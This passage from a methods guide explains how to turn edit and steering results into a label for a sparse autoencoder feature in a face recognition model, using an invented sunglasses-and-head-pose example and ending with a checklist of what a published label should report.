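Edited photographs remain the more direct test of what activates the feature, because the recognition model processes them without a decoder.

### From results to a label

The table assumes that the edits worked and that the control edits had little effect.

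| Results on new people | Label |
|---|---|
| Adding the concept activates the feature at every yaw tested, and removing it switches the feature off. Changing yaw, identity or setting has little effect. | The concept |
| Changing the nuisance variable changes the activation with or without the concept. Changing the concept has little effect. | The nuisance variable |
| Each property alone has little effect, but both together activate the feature. | The combination, with both properties named |
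| The concept activates the feature, but so does something else when the concept is absent. | Several meanings, each listed |
| The control edits have similar effects, the editors disagree, or the intervals are too wide to choose between explanations. | Unresolved |

Many features will fall between two rows. If sunglasses add 6 to the activation and a turned head adds 1, "sunglasses" is a reasonable label, but the effect of yaw should appear next to it. The edits can also miss a second meaning, so it is worth checking images that activate the feature but contain no sunglasses.

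The first invented grid, with its three frequent people and many turned heads, shows how the table works. Suppose a researcher tests fifty new people, along with the three frequent ones, and gets one of two sets of average activations:

| Picture | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| New people, frontal, no sunglasses | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| New people, turned, no sunglasses | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New people, frontal, sunglasses | 5.9 | 0.9 |
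| New people, turned, sunglasses | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| New people, turned, clear glasses | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The three people, turned, no sunglasses | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The three people, turned, sunglasses | 7.0 | 7.1 |

In outcome A, sunglasses raise the activation by 5.7 on frontal faces and 5.9 on turned heads, while turning the head adds at most 0.4, so the label is "sunglasses". The three people activate the feature slightly more strongly than others when they wear sunglasses, which may be enough to explain why they fill so much of the grid. Without sunglasses, their faces hardly activate it.

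In outcome B, sunglasses add 5.8 on turned heads but 0.7 on frontal faces. The label is "sunglasses on a turned head", and it includes the direction of the turn if the researcher tested only one side. Averaging over both poses would give a sunglasses effect of about 3.3 and hide the fact that the effect depends on pose.

Steering separately tests whether the feature affects matching. Suppose that in outcome A, removing the feature's contribution from a picture with sunglasses raises its similarity to a bare-eyed picture of the same person from 0.52 to 0.53, and that changing the template by the same amount in random directions does the same. The label "sunglasses" is still correct, but the experiment found no specific effect on matching. Suppose that in outcome B, removing the feature's contribution raises the similarity from 0.45 to 0.51, while random changes of the same size raise it only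 to 0.46. That feature does affect matching, although its label is narrower.

If the original label was "sunglasses", outcome B requires a new label, which needs its own test because the researcher wrote it to fit these results. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates this cycle for vision models. A software agent proposes an attribute, tests the model on images with and without it, and looks for another explanation if the results contradict its proposal.

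A published label should report:

1. The model, layer, SAE and feature number, and how often the feature is active.
2. The dataset, the number of images inspected and the part of the activation range they came from.
3. The number of distinct people, the largest share, the effective number of identities and the baseline for comparison, before and after removing duplicates.
4. The signed mean and mean absolute yaw for the selected images and the baseline, with the number of failed estimates.
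5. The other nuisance variables checked, and the results of any matched comparisons.
6. The method used to edit or render images, the number of people, the activation for each version, the control edits and the number of discarded pairs.
7. The layer and strength used for steering, the effect on the model, the results for random directions, and any decoder or judge involved. If nobody steered the feature, the report should state that.
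8. The exceptions found and the explanations that remain possible.
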